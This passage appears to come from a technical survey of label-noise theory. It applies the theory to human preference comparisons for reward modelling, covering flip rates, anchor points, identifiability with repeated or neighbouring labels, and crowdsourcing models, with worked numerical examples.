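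The guarantees are weaker when the link is unknown. With m labels and a known link, Kakade and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated vote shares shrinks roughly like m^(−1/2). With an unknown link, their rate is m^(−1/3), or m^(−1/4) if the bound must not depend on the number of features. By these bounds, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as many labels when the link is known and 8 or 16 times as many when it isn't.

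Under Massart noise, computationally efficient algorithms for arbitrary data can get stuck at an error close to the highest flip rate. The Isotron is also efficient, and its guarantee covers arbitrary data with features of bounded size. It avoids this error limit because its guarantee requires the flip rates to follow the same weighted sum as the true labels.

Menon and colleagues tested the Isotron on handwritten digits. They discarded images that were too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, then flipped labels more often near the boundary. With 45% of labels flipped, the Isotron told 6s from 7s with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for ridge regression, a standard linear method. With 16% flipped, both reached about 99%. On 0s and 9s from another dataset, ridge regression was slightly more accurate with 12% flipped. These tests favour the Isotron because the researchers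 generated noise that fits the assumption.

### Why a tie between two responses splits the vote evenly

Keeping the order is not enough to locate the line between A and B, because a tie could have a vote share of 0.4 or 0.6. Menon and colleagues guarantee the best classifier only when the two flip rates are equal. Comparisons have a symmetry that determines the line even when the rates differ. The derivation below is not in their paper, which does not discuss comparisons, but it needs only their formula for the vote share and their result on order.

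Take a comparison x and its mirror image x′, which has the same two responses in opposite positions. Suppose that swapping the responses has these effects:

- The score changes sign: s(x′) = −s(x).
- The clean probability becomes η(x′) = 1 − η(x), since the better response is the same one in a different place.
- The flip rates trade places: ρ₁(x′) = ρ₋₁(x) and ρ₋₁(x′) = ρ₁(x). Missing a better response is the same mistake wherever the response stands.

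Putting these into the formula for the vote share gives

vote share(x′) = (1 − ρ₋₁(x)) · (1 − η(x)) + ρ₁(x) · η(x) = 1 − vote share(x).

At a tie the score is 0, so swapping the two responses leaves it unchanged. The share of votes for the first response therefore stays the same too. Swapping also changes that share from p to 1 − p, so p = 1 − p, which gives p = ½.

Suppose A is more likely to be better, so η(x) > ½ and η(x′) < ½. Because the vote share preserves the order of η, vote share(x′) < vote share(x). But vote share(x′) is 1 − vote share(x), so the vote share for A is above ½. The same argument works for B. The best classifier for the votes is therefore also the best classifier for the true labels.

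For example, if η = 0.8, ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₋₁ = 0.3, A gets 0.78 of the votes in either position.

Under this symmetry, the two flip rates are equal at a tie. When A is the stronger response, the condition on the difference requires ρ₁ ≤ ρ₋₁, so annotators may favour the stronger response but not the weaker one. This excludes the earlier case in which annotators erred only when A was better and the majority chose wrongly.

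Position bias breaks the symmetry. If annotators favour whichever response they read first, they might choose one of two equally good responses with probability 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Shuffling the order restores the symmetry as long as the model doesn't see the positions, and a reward model that scores each response separately doesn't see them.

If the score is the reward gap, the assumption also rules out the earlier example, in which Bradley–Terry training ranked three responses wrongly although every majority was right. Annotators in that example were less reliable on A against C, the widest gap, than on B against C. Under symmetric boundary-consistent noise, the better of two responses wins their direct comparison and gets at least as large a vote share against every other response as the worse one does. If every pair is compared equally often, the better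 response therefore gets more votes in total, and Bradley–Terry training ranks it higher.

### Reward gaps survive only up to an increasing transformation

The size of the gaps is lost. In both explanations in the table, clean probabilities follow Bradley–Terry and each comparison has a single flip rate.

| Vote share for A | True gap if annotators add no errors | True gap if they do | Flip rate in that case |
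|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 1 | 23.5% |
| 0.73 | 1 | 2 | 19.7% |
| 0.88 | 2 | 3 | 7.9% |

The flip rates fall as the gap widens, so the second explanation meets every condition of the model. The gaps have the same order in both explanations, but the widest gap is four times the narrowest in one and three times in the other. The difference in ratio matters for RLHF because the trained model depends on the size of the gaps.

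Chains of comparisons can recover part of this. Suppose A beats B with 0.73 of the votes, and B beats C with the same share. If annotators add no errors, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A should get 0.88 of the votes against C. In the other explanation, each gap is 2 and annotator errors lower the shares to 0.73, so the gap between A and C is 4. The flip rate at that gap can be at most 7.9%, so A should get at least 0.91 of the votes.

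Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version for votes that depend on the reward gap through an unknown link function. Maximising AUC over pairs of comparisons recovers the gaps up to an increasing transformation. If the data also contain enough chains of three responses to cover the whole range of gaps, the gaps are determined up to a constant factor, because gaps add up along a chain and the only increasing transformations that preserve all those sums multiply every gap by the same constant.

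A learner cannot recover the common scale from any chain. For example, a flip rate of ¼ · (1 − tanh²(gap/4)), which is 25% at a tie and falls as the gap grows, makes every gap look half its true size. Losing the scale matters less than it may seem, at least where chains exist, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on RLHF as halving the penalty β. Instead of setting β, Kallus limits how far the language model may drift from the original one, and the best model under that limit does not depend on the scale. But in typical preference data, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response appears in only one comparison, so a learner has to build chains from similar responses.

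Kallus also simulated training with 1,000 comparisons and a link that grew flatter around ties. At the most distorted setting, the higher-scored response won about 56% of the votes when the score gap was 1 and about 94% when it was 2. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons and assumes the Bradley–Terry link, achieved less reward as the distortion grew. A method that re-estimated the link during training did best at every setting. The AUC method also got worse, because its practical version replaces the exact AUC with a smooth logistic approximation.

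### Order consistency in reward modelling

Sun and colleagues use the same idea for reward models. They assume that each response has a definite true reward and that annotators pick the higher-reward response with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the size of the reward gap and ξ is an increasing function with values between ½ and 1. This is boundary-consistent noise in which the true label is deterministic and the flip rate is 1 − ξ(Δr). The Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, and Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, are special cases.

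A reward model is order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does. Developers can measure only a model's agreement with annotators, so Sun and colleagues ask whether high agreement implies order consistency. Suppose the model disagrees with at most a fraction δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15, and annotators are highly accurate on all but a fraction κ of comparisons. They prove that the model then orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the comparisons correctly.

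This guarantee is weak for realistic annotators. Sun and colleagues simulate annotators who err between 5% and 38% of the time, a range they consider realistic. Even at 5%, the true order disagrees with 5% of the labels, and under this assumption no model can disagree with fewer. The most favourable ε and δ then guarantee a correct order in only about 11% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A simple count gives a stronger guarantee. A model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so if each happens in 5% of comparisons, the model misorders at most 10%. For noisier annotators, the better argument is that the majority is right on every pair when ξ is above ½, so the true order remains the best classifier for the votes.

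The near-tie assumption also implies that developers can reduce errors by choosing pairs with wider reward gaps. For normally distributed rewards, Sun and colleagues calculate that a tenfold increase in variance raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3% with the same annotators. They also prove that pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap and, under mild conditions, reduces errors. The proof assumes that annotators are as good at comparing answers to different questions as answers to the same one, which seems optimistic.

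### Errors that do not depend on the gap

All of these results fail if the errors depend on something other than the gap. In a mild case, annotators are careless on technical prompts and careful elsewhere. Flip rates of 0.4 on technical prompts and 0.1 elsewhere can reverse the order of two comparisons, as in the earlier example, but the better response still gets most of the votes in both.

Length can be more harmful because it differs between the two responses in a pair. Suppose annotators fail to choose the better response 35% of the time when it is shorter and 5% of the time when it is longer.

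| Reward gap in favour of A | η | A is the | Vote share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | shorter response | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | longer response | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | shorter response | 0.42 |

A gets fewer votes when it is most likely to be the better response than it does in a less certain case, and in the last row the majority picks the response that is probably worse. A shorter response needs a gap of more than 1.1 to win a majority in this example. Both flip rates are well below one half, and swapping the responses still swaps the flip rates. The condition that fails is equal vote shares at ties, because A's share in a tie is 0.35 if A is shorter and 0.65 if A is longer.

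This may be undetectable from the votes. If annotators vote by the Bradley–Terry formula but add a fixed bonus to the longer response, a reward model can fit their votes perfectly by including the bonus in its scores. The vote shares then rise smoothly with the model's scores, as they would if the assumption were true, but the model has learned to rank responses by quality plus length.

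## Proofs that restrict how flip rates vary: parts, groups and smoothness

Another family of methods tries to measure flip rates, because limiting them or assuming that they peak at ties does not reveal what they are. These methods restrict how the transition matrix T(x) may change between examples, so that flip rates measured on a few well-understood examples carry over to the rest. If that works, the learner can undo the noise and recover the clean probabilities and the size of the reward gaps.

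### Part-dependent noise, step by step

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, assume that the errors on an example depend only on its parts. They draw on psychological evidence that people recognise objects from their parts, so an annotator who misreads one part will tend to mislabel every picture containing it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a neural network on the noisy labels and describe each example by the network's internal features.
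2. Find r parts, which are vectors in the same feature space, and approximate each example by a weighted average of them. The weights h₁(x), …, hᵣ(x) are never negative and sum to 1.
3. Give each part j its own transition matrix Pʲ, and assume that the example's weights also mix these matrices: T(x) ≈ Σ hⱼ(x)Pʲ.
4. Read the flip rates at anchor points off the noisy labels.
5. Solve for the part matrices, then use the formula in step 3 for every other example.

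Each anchor point gives one equation for one true label, so finding r part rates requires at least r anchor points for each true label.

Take two parts and two anchor points for A. The first has weights (0.8, 0.2) and a flip rate of 0.16, and the second has weights (0.3, 0.7) and a flip rate of 0.31. The part rates p₁ and p₂ must satisfy

0.8 · p₁ + 0.2 · p₂ = 0.16

0.3 · p₁ + 0.7 · p₂ = 0.31,

which gives p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.4. A comparison with equal weights then has a flip rate of 0.25 when A is better. If two anchor points for B give the same part rates, a vote share of 0.65 for that comparison converts to a clean probability of 0.8.

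The algebra is sound, but step 3 is an assumption. The labels don't show that the weights used to rebuild an example's features also determine its flip rate. The weights can't be recovered from the flip rates either, because part rates of 0 and 0.5 with weights (0.68, 0.32) and (0.38, 0.62) also give 0.16 and 0.31. Xia and colleagues therefore take the weights from the features, on the grounds that a part should matter about as much for labelling an example as for perceiving it. They concede that this assumption and the need for anchor points "might be strong".

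Wrong weights can go unnoticed. Suppose the errors at the two anchor points really follow weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), so that the flip rates are 0.22 and 0.34. Solving with the original weights gives part rates of 0.17 and 0.41, which fit both anchor points perfectly. A third anchor point could reveal the mistake, because two part rates will not usually fit three equations. As a safeguard, Xia and colleagues add a correction to the estimated matrices and learn it together with the classifier, but this correction is also learned from noisy labels.

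They also measured how closely their matrices matched the true ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting half the labels. The part-based matrices came much closer than a single matrix for the whole dataset, and the number of parts made little difference. This is weak evidence for comparisons because their program drew each image's flip rate at random and used the image's features only to choose among the nine wrong labels. A comparison with two labels has only one wrong label, so the same program would produce errors unrelated to the comparison's content.

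### Finding anchor points

Without known anchor points, the usual method is to train a model to predict the noisy labels and pick the examples with the most one-sided predictions. This makes sense under class-dependent noise because the vote share rises steadily with the clean probability, so it is most extreme at the anchor points.

Under instance-dependent noise, the search favours examples with low flip rates. An anchor point with a flip rate of 0.3 has a vote share of 0.7, while an example with a clean probability of 0.95 and a flip rate of 0.02 has a vote share of 0.93. The search picks the second example even though it is not an anchor point.

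This bias is a particular problem for part-dependent noise, because estimating it requires anchor points with different mixes of parts. In the two-part case, the search would tend to miss the anchor point with a flip rate of 0.31 and select examples dominated by the more reliable part. Suppose it finds two true anchor points, with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). If the measured flip rates are off by one percentage point in opposite directions, the estimated flip rate for the second part can move from 0.40 to 0.57. With the original pair of anchor points, the same errors move it only to 0.42.

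*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* points out that, with many features, an estimate of the vote share at even a single point improves very slowly as labels are added. In the standard worst-case bound for a simple kind of smooth function of ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many labels. The paper instead selects a group of examples where one noisy label is especially common and averages over the group, so the random error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Some bias remains if the group includes examples from the other class. With flip rates of 0.2 and 5% of the group truly belonging to the other class, the estimate settles at 0.23 instead of 0.2. The proof assumes class-dependent noise, so it doesn't cover flip rates that vary within the group.

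Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, weaken the requirement, again for class-dependent noise. Among all matrices that could explain the noisy labels, they choose the one whose columns enclose the smallest volume. With three labels, the columns are the corners of a triangle that contains every example's noisy label probabilities. Examples spread along the sides can determine the triangle without reaching its corners.

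Comparisons have only two labels, so the triangle shrinks to a line segment, and only examples at its ends can determine where those ends are. Their condition therefore still requires anchor points. If both flip rates are 0.2 and clean probabilities range only from 0.1 to 0.9, vote shares range from 0.26 to 0.74, and fitting the smallest segment gives flip rates of 0.26 instead of 0.2.

### Similar examples and hidden error modes

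In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that fixing the number of parts in advance may be too crude. They assume only that closer examples have more similar transition matrices. They train a network to output T(x) and penalise it when neighbouring examples with the same noisy label get different matrices.

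With this assumption, an anchor point also limits the flip rates of examples near it. If a flip rate changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, an anchor point two units away determines it to within 0.1. Smoothness alone can't determine T(x) uniquely, even with unlimited data, although Cheng and colleagues argue that it should. A flip rate of 0 everywhere and a flip rate of 0.1 everywhere are both smooth, and both are consistent with any vote shares between 0.1 and 0.9. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) similarly notes that even when noise does not vary with the example, the data do not determine its rates without further structure. In practice, Cheng and colleagues first extract examples whose labels they trust and learn the matrices from those.

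*MIND* (Ren, 2026) also uses a mixture of a few matrices, but ties them to hidden error modes instead of visible parts. The method targets labels produced by other models, whose mistakes tend to cluster, for instance on thin objects in three-dimensional scans. Ren bounds the error of approximating a smoothly varying T(x) with K matrices. The bound shrinks like K^(−1/D), where D is the number of independent ways the noise varies. Halving the bound takes twice as many matrices when D = 1 and 32 times as many when D = 5.

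Ren also states a theorem that the noisy data determine the matrices if each mode has its own region, where no other mode occurs and the correct label is the most likely one. These conditions are too weak, because with a single mode every example lies in that mode's region, and flip rates of 0 and 0.1 again fit the same votes. The theorem needs another condition, such as anchor points within each region.

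### Groups that share a transition matrix

A developer might instead divide comparisons into groups, such as coding questions and medical questions, and assume one matrix per group. If the groups are known, the noise within each is class-dependent, and one anchor point per true label in each group is enough. Liu and colleagues prove that features of the examples can take the place of anchor points if they meet two requirements:

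- Each feature is informative, meaning that its distribution depends on the true label.
- The features and the noisy label are conditionally independent given the true label. Once the true label is known, none of them helps to predict another.

Such a feature works like another noisy annotator. If a better response cites a source 70% of the time and a worse one 40% of the time, a citation is a noisy vote on which response is better. With enough independent votes, we can work out how reliable each one is from how often they agree with each other.

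The proof uses a 1970s theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Each observation has a Kruskal rank, the largest number k such that any k values of the hidden variable give it linearly independent distributions. The theorem requires the ranks of p observations to sum to at least 2 × (number of hidden values) + p − 1. With two possible true labels, the noisy label and each informative feature have rank 2. For d features the condition is 2 + 2d ≥ 4 + d, so two features are enough. With K possible labels, K features are enough.

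If the groups are hidden, the learner must recover the group along with the true label. Liu and colleagues' condition is then 2|G|K − 1 features for |G| groups and K labels. With two labels, that is 7 features for two groups and 19 for five. Each feature must also have a different distribution for every combination of group and true label. Even then, the result identifies the combinations only up to renaming. Assuming that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 settles which label is which when the groups are known, but when they are hidden the learner also has to work out which combinations belong to the same group.

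Merging groups can cause errors when their flip rates differ. If one group has a flip rate of 0.1 and another 0.4, the errors from using any single estimate for both add up to at least 0.3. Using 0.25 for both converts a vote share of 0.82 in the more reliable group to a clean probability of 1.14, which is impossible.

Liu and colleagues also treat part-dependent noise as a case of hidden groups, with one group for each distinct set of weights. Ten sets of weights would need 39 features, and the theorem gives no finite number for weights that vary continuously. It therefore supports part-dependent models only when few sets of weights occur.

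An experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise estimated one average matrix of flip rates for the whole dataset. The estimated entries were off by 8.4 percentage points on average with features from a network trained on noisy labels, and by 2.5 points with features from a method designed to separate independent properties. The second set of features improved the estimate, but an average matrix does not show how flip rates vary from image to image.

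Conditional independence is hard to defend for comparisons. Longer responses tend to have more headings and citations, regardless of which response is better. If annotators favour length, their labels also correlate with length when the true label is held fixed. A learner that fits one hidden cause to all these correlations may recover which response is longer and use that as the true label.

### Causal models

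The distribution of the examples can also help if the true label influences the examples, as when the number on a house determines what a photograph of it shows. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, use this dependence to find clusters in the images, then use reliable noisy labels to decide which class each cluster represents. They say that modelling the examples "encourages" identifiability, which is weaker than proving it.

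Most comparisons reverse the causal order in Yao and colleagues' model. A language model writes two responses, and their content then determines which is better. Clusters of such pairs could reflect topic or length as easily as quality. The causal order matches theirs when a developer makes the worse response by damaging a good one, but then the developer already knows the true label.

In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024), Li, Chang and colleagues split each example into a noise-resistant component, which determines the true label, and a noise-sensitive component, which affects annotators' errors. For comparisons of responses, these could be factual accuracy and length. They prove that the effect of the true label on the noisy label is identifiable if the learner recovers the noise-sensitive component. But the resulting formula is the probability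 of the noisy label given the true label and that component, so the learner still needs true labels. In their place, the training method uses noisy labels that the network fits with little error. If most annotators prefer the longer response, those labels can wrongly favor it too.

### What parts and anchor points would be for comparisons

The natural candidates for parts are the qualities on which responses differ, such as accuracy, tone, length and format. In Xia and colleagues' model, a comparison could then be 60% about accuracy and 40% about length.

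The parts need to capture which response each quality favours. Suppose the weights record only that the responses differ in length, so swapping A and B leaves them unchanged. If annotators also treat the two positions alike, the model must give both true labels the same flip rate. It then cannot represent annotators who err mainly when the shorter response is better. To do so, its parts would have to distinguish "A is longer" from "B is longer".

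Averaging is also a problem because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the rates it combines. Suppose annotators err 10% of the time when responses differ only in accuracy and 40% when they differ only in length. The model then gives every pair that differs in both a rate between 10% and 40%. But annotators might err only 2% of the time when the more accurate response is also longer, and 60% when it is shorter.

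A developer could treat each combination as a separate part. Four qualities that each favour A or B produce 16 combinations, so the method needs at least 16 anchor points for each true label. Swapping the responses turns an anchor point for A into one for B, so the developer has to find only half as many. Some combinations may have no anchor points for one of the labels. For example, if B is ahead on all four qualities, A can hardly be the better response with certainty.

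Which pairs count as anchor points depends on what "better" means. If an external standard defines it, an anchor point could be a right and a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, or two programs, only one of which passes the tests. If "better" means what people would choose on reflection, a sensible answer paired with gibberish would qualify. If it means the majority's choice, enough votes on a pair reveal both its true label and its flip rate, so anchor points are unnecessary.

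### Anchor points and errors near ties

Anchor points fit badly with the assumption that errors are most common near ties. When one answer is sensible and the other is gibberish, the true label is almost certain, but annotators also rarely get it wrong. The flip rate for that pair need not apply to two sensible answers of similar quality. Part-dependent noise implies that it does apply whenever the two comparisons have the same weights. Errors can be part-dependent and also most common near ties only if the weights reflect how close the responses are in quality, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

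Suppose the flip rate estimated from anchor points is 0.25 for comparisons with equal weights, but the actual rate near a tie is 0.4. For a close comparison with a vote share of 0.54, the learner then computes a clean probability of 0.58 instead of 0.70 and a reward gap of about 0.3 instead of 0.8. It still picks the right response, because the flip rate is the same for both true labels and below one half.

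With a length bias, the learner can pick the wrong response. In the earlier example, the flip rate was 35% when the better response was shorter and 5% when it was longer, and a shorter response A with a clean probability of 0.62 got 42% of the votes. If the bias is weaker at the anchor points, where the difference in quality is obvious, the corresponding rates there might be 5% and 1%. Correcting with these rates gives A a clean probability of 0.44 instead of 0.62, so the learner picks B.

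Smoothness has the same difficulty, because estimates near a tie depend on anchor points that may be far away. Dividing comparisons by topic doesn't remove this difficulty if each topic contains both obvious and close cases. Xu and colleagues avoid anchor points by modelling the flip rate from measured properties such as length and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model), but they have to assume something about how those properties affect errors.

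However, a true label can be certain without being obvious. A long proof with one subtle mistake is certainly worse than the corrected version, even if 40% of annotators prefer it. If an external standard defines the true label, a developer could choose anchor points that range from easy to hard and measure flip rates across that range. The hard ones would have to come from tests or expert checks, because a search for one-sided votes would miss them.

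## Proofs that use three noisy labels: repeated annotation and agreeing neighbours

A learner can also measure flip rates without anchor points, by collecting several noisy labels for the same true label. Liu and colleagues proved that three independent, informative labels per example identify T(x), up to renaming the classes, and that one or two are not enough. The theorem requires both true labels to occur, but if one response in a pair is simply better, only one of them does. Extra votes on that pair then only help estimate its vote share, so a developer has to combine votes from many comparisons and assume that these have the same flip rates.

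### Three unknowns need three equations

Each example has three unknowns: η, ρ₁ and ρ₋₁. Suppose annotators err independently, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. Then

probability that one label is A = η(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η)ρ₋₁

probability that two labels are both A = η(1 − ρ₁)² + (1 − η)ρ₋₁²

probability that three labels are all A = η(1 − ρ₁)³ + (1 − η)ρ₋₁³.

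One label gives the first equation, and each further label adds one more. Two labels give only two equations for three unknowns, because the probability that both labels are B follows from the first two equations.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, η is 0.7 and the flip rates ρ₁ and ρ₋₁ are both 0.2, so one label is A 62% of the time and two labels are both A 46% of the time. These percentages are the same, up to rounding, if η is 0.8, ρ₁ is 0.242 and ρ₋₁ is 0.07. A third label distinguishes the two cases, because all three labels are A in 36.1% of triples in the first case and 34.8% in the second.

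The proof uses Kruskal's condition from the previous section, which sets a minimum for the total Kruskal rank of the noisy labels. With K classes, a noisy label is informative if its transition matrix is invertible, and it then has Kruskal rank K. Three informative labels have a total rank of 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 when K is at least 2. Two have a total of 2K, which is always below the required 2K + 1.

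For comparisons, a label is informative unless the two flip rates sum to exactly 1. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, object that it is unclear what must be true of an annotator for the matrix to be invertible. They show that without this condition, an example needs 2K − 1 labels for K classes. That is 19 labels for ten classes and three for two, so the two results agree for comparisons.

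"Up to renaming" means that the equations do not determine which class is which. An η of 0.7 with flip rates of 0.2 fits exactly as well as an η of 0.3 with flip rates of 0.8. Assuming that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 rules out the second solution.

### More votes on one comparison

Kruskal's theorem assumes that every value of the hidden variable has positive probability. If A is certainly better, η is 1, and the three equations reduce to 1 − ρ₁, its square and its cube. The second and third add no information to the first, and none of them contains ρ₋₁.

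Suppose response A gets 40% of the votes against response B. A could be better with a flip rate of 0.6, or B could be better with a flip rate of 0.4. In either case, two votes will both favour A 16% of the time, and three will all favour A 6.4% of the time. A thousand more votes would only make the estimate of the 40% more precise.

To observe the mixture in the equations, the learner needs many examples that look the same, each with its own true label and three votes. Uncertainty about the true label of a single pair isn't enough. Even if the learner's information leaves a 70% chance that A is better, one of the responses is actually better, and every vote on the pair concerns that same fact.

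If "better" instead means what each annotator personally prefers, the votes on a comparison are independent draws from the population and share no true label. Again, only the vote share matters.

Liu and colleagues use their theorem to argue that robust training methods do not remove the need for repeated labels. For comparisons, that argument depends on finding groups that share flip rates.

### Pooling votes across comparisons

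In a group of comparisons with the same flip rates, η in the three equations becomes the share of comparisons where A is better. Three votes on each comparison are then enough to solve them, and can even show that a majority is wrong.

Suppose A is always the longer response in a group of comparisons and is truly better in half of them. Annotators choose B 10% of the time when A is better, but choose A 70% of the time when B is better, as in the last row of the opening table. The longer response then gets 90% of the votes in half of the comparisons and 70% in the other half, or 80% on average.

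| Votes for A out of three | Share of comparisons | Share if A got 80% of votes everywhere | Probability that A is truly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.6% | 51.2% | 68% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 38.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4% |

The second and third columns differ because votes on the same comparison tend to agree. From the second column alone, the learner can recover the vote shares of 0.9 and 0.7 and the even split between them. If it assumes that these shares correspond to the two true labels and that the flip rates sum to less than 1, it gets the correct flip rates of 0.1 and 0.7. With these rates, a two-to-one vote for A counts as evidence for B.

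But the same votes would arise if A were better in every comparison, with half of the comparisons easy (90% of votes for A) and half hard (70%). The flip rates would then vary within the group, which the theorem does not allow, but we cannot tell from the votes which explanation is right. Pooling reveals two kinds of comparison, and we have to assume that A is better in one kind and B is better in the other.

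The estimates can also be very sensitive to small measurement errors when the two vote shares are close. Here the probability that two votes both favour A is 0.65. If the learner measured it as 0.651 and measured the other two probabilities exactly, the estimated flip rates would move from 0.1 and 0.7 to about 0.16 and 0.54.

Shuffling positions makes one case simpler. This calculation isn't in Liu and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their equations. If the flip rate ρ is the same for both true labels and A is better half the time, ρ is the only unknown, and two votes on the same comparison agree with probability

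1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ).

Two votes per comparison are therefore enough. If the two votes agree 68% of the time, the flip rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, and choosing 0.2 assumes that the majority in this group tends to be right.

### Borrowing labels from neighbours

Repeated annotation is expensive, and most datasets have one label per example. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) uses the labels of similar examples instead. Its main condition, clusterability, is that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, which the learner doesn't have to know. The three recorded labels can then be treated as three noisy versions of that true label.

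Suppose a set of photographs contains only cats and dogs. People labelled 52% of the photographs "cat". A photograph and its nearest neighbour both have the label "cat" in 38.8% of cases, and a photograph and both neighbours do in 30.76%. Write p for the true share of cats, u for the probability that a cat gets the label "cat", and v for the probability that a dog does. The agreement equations are

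first order: p·u + (1 − p)·v = 0.52

second order: p·u² + (1 − p)·v² = 0.388

third order: p·u³ + (1 − p)·v³ = 0.3076.

The sum and product of u and v follow directly:

u + v = (0.3076 − 0.52 × 0.388) / (0.388 − 0.52²) = 0.9

u · v = 0.9 × 0.52 − 0.388 = 0.08.

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.8 and 0.1. If u is 0.8, the first equation gives p = 0.6. So 60% of the photographs show cats, 20% of cats are labelled "dog", and 10% of dogs are labelled "cat". The renamed solution has 40% cats, with 90% of cats and 80% of dogs mislabelled. Zhu, Song and Liu exclude it by assuming that each class receives its own label more often than any other. This assumption also excludes the flip rate of 0.7 in the earlier example, which the weaker condition on the sum allows.

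They prove that the solution is unique for any number of classes if the transition matrix can be inverted and the learner knows the agreement probabilities exactly. Their estimator works on finite data in three steps:

1. Describe each example by a neural network's internal features, and find its two nearest neighbours.
2. Count how often each pattern of one, two and three labels occurs.
3. Search by gradient descent for the class shares and the transition matrix whose predicted patterns come closest to these counts.

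A simpler method would relabel each example by majority vote among its three labels, but with a flip rate of 0.3, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. Counting patterns avoids this problem because the learner estimates flip rates for the dataset without deciding which individual labels are wrong.

It also uses far more of the data than anchor-point methods do. In a simplified setting, Zhu, Song and Liu prove that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. For anchor-point methods, the number that matters is the number of anchor points. If one example in a hundred is an anchor point, the anchor-point error is about ten times as large, ignoring constants.

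For instance-dependent noise, the method needs two kinds of similarity:

- An example and its two nearest neighbours share a true label.
- A larger neighbourhood, from which the learner collects its counts, shares one transition matrix T(x).

Small violations of the first condition cause limited error. Suppose the classes are equally common, the flip rate is 0.2, and 10% of nearest neighbours belong to the other class. Estimating the flip rate from how often the noisy labels of an example and its nearest neighbour agree would give 0.23. Neighbouring images usually share a class when the features are good, but the condition is harder to meet for comparisons. Two prompts may ask for similar sums, with the correct answer in position A in one and position B in the other. Features that capture topic, length and style would make these comparisons neighbours although their true labels differ. To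 separate them, the features would have to capture which response is better, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

The second condition, equal flip rates within a neighbourhood, is more plausible for smaller neighbourhoods, but these are also more likely to contain only one true label, when both are needed. Zhu, Song and Liu note that if a class is missing from a neighbourhood, its flip rates there could take any value, and they use estimates from the whole dataset instead. With comparisons, a developer could make both labels occur by adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped, but this would not help, because the same votes would still fit either a flip rate of 0.6 with A better or one of 0.4 with B better.

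Nguyen and colleagues also use neighbours, but they generate the extra labels by computer. They estimate an example's label probabilities from its label and its neighbours' labels, draw many labels from this estimate, and infer the true label from the draws. Drawing labels from an estimate can't add information to it, so any improvement must come from averaging over neighbours and from the method's other assumptions. In the faster version of their algorithm, the draws for an example are independent and come from a single set of probabilities, which is the case where we can learn only the vote share from extra labels.

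### Annotators with their own flip rates

So far we have assumed that every annotator has the same flip rates. Models of crowdsourcing, where many paid workers each label part of a dataset, usually give each annotator a separate transition matrix. The standard model, from Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that annotators err independently given the true label and that each annotator's flip rates are the same for every example.

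Under this model, the best way to combine labels is a weighted vote rather than a simple majority. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, an annotator with flip rate ρ should have a weight of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). That is 2.2 for a flip rate of 0.1 and 0.85 for a flip rate of 0.3, so one careful annotator outweighs two careless ones. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error of the best combination falls exponentially as annotators are added, if the flip rates are known.

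Three annotators are enough to find the rates. The survey's condition is that the three label enough of the same examples and that each one's transition matrix can be inverted. The calculation is short if each annotator's flip rate is the same for both true labels, a natural assumption for comparisons with shuffled positions. Two annotators i and j then agree at a rate that satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ρᵢ)(1 − 2ρⱼ).

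Suppose the first annotator agrees with the second on 74% of comparisons and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2ρ₁)² = 0.64, so the first annotator's flip rate could be 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the second annotator and 0.3 for the third. Flip rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit equally well, and to rule them out the developer must know that at least one annotator is right more often than not.

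The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating the true labels from the current flip rates and estimating the flip rates from the current labels. It scales well to large datasets but can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, even when the flip rates are identifiable.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, remove the independence assumption. They train a classifier together with one transition matrix per annotator, and prove that this recovers both from enough data if each class has a near-anchor point and an annotator who is a near-perfect specialist in that class. Annotators may err together because the method fits each annotator's labels separately and never uses how often those labels agree.

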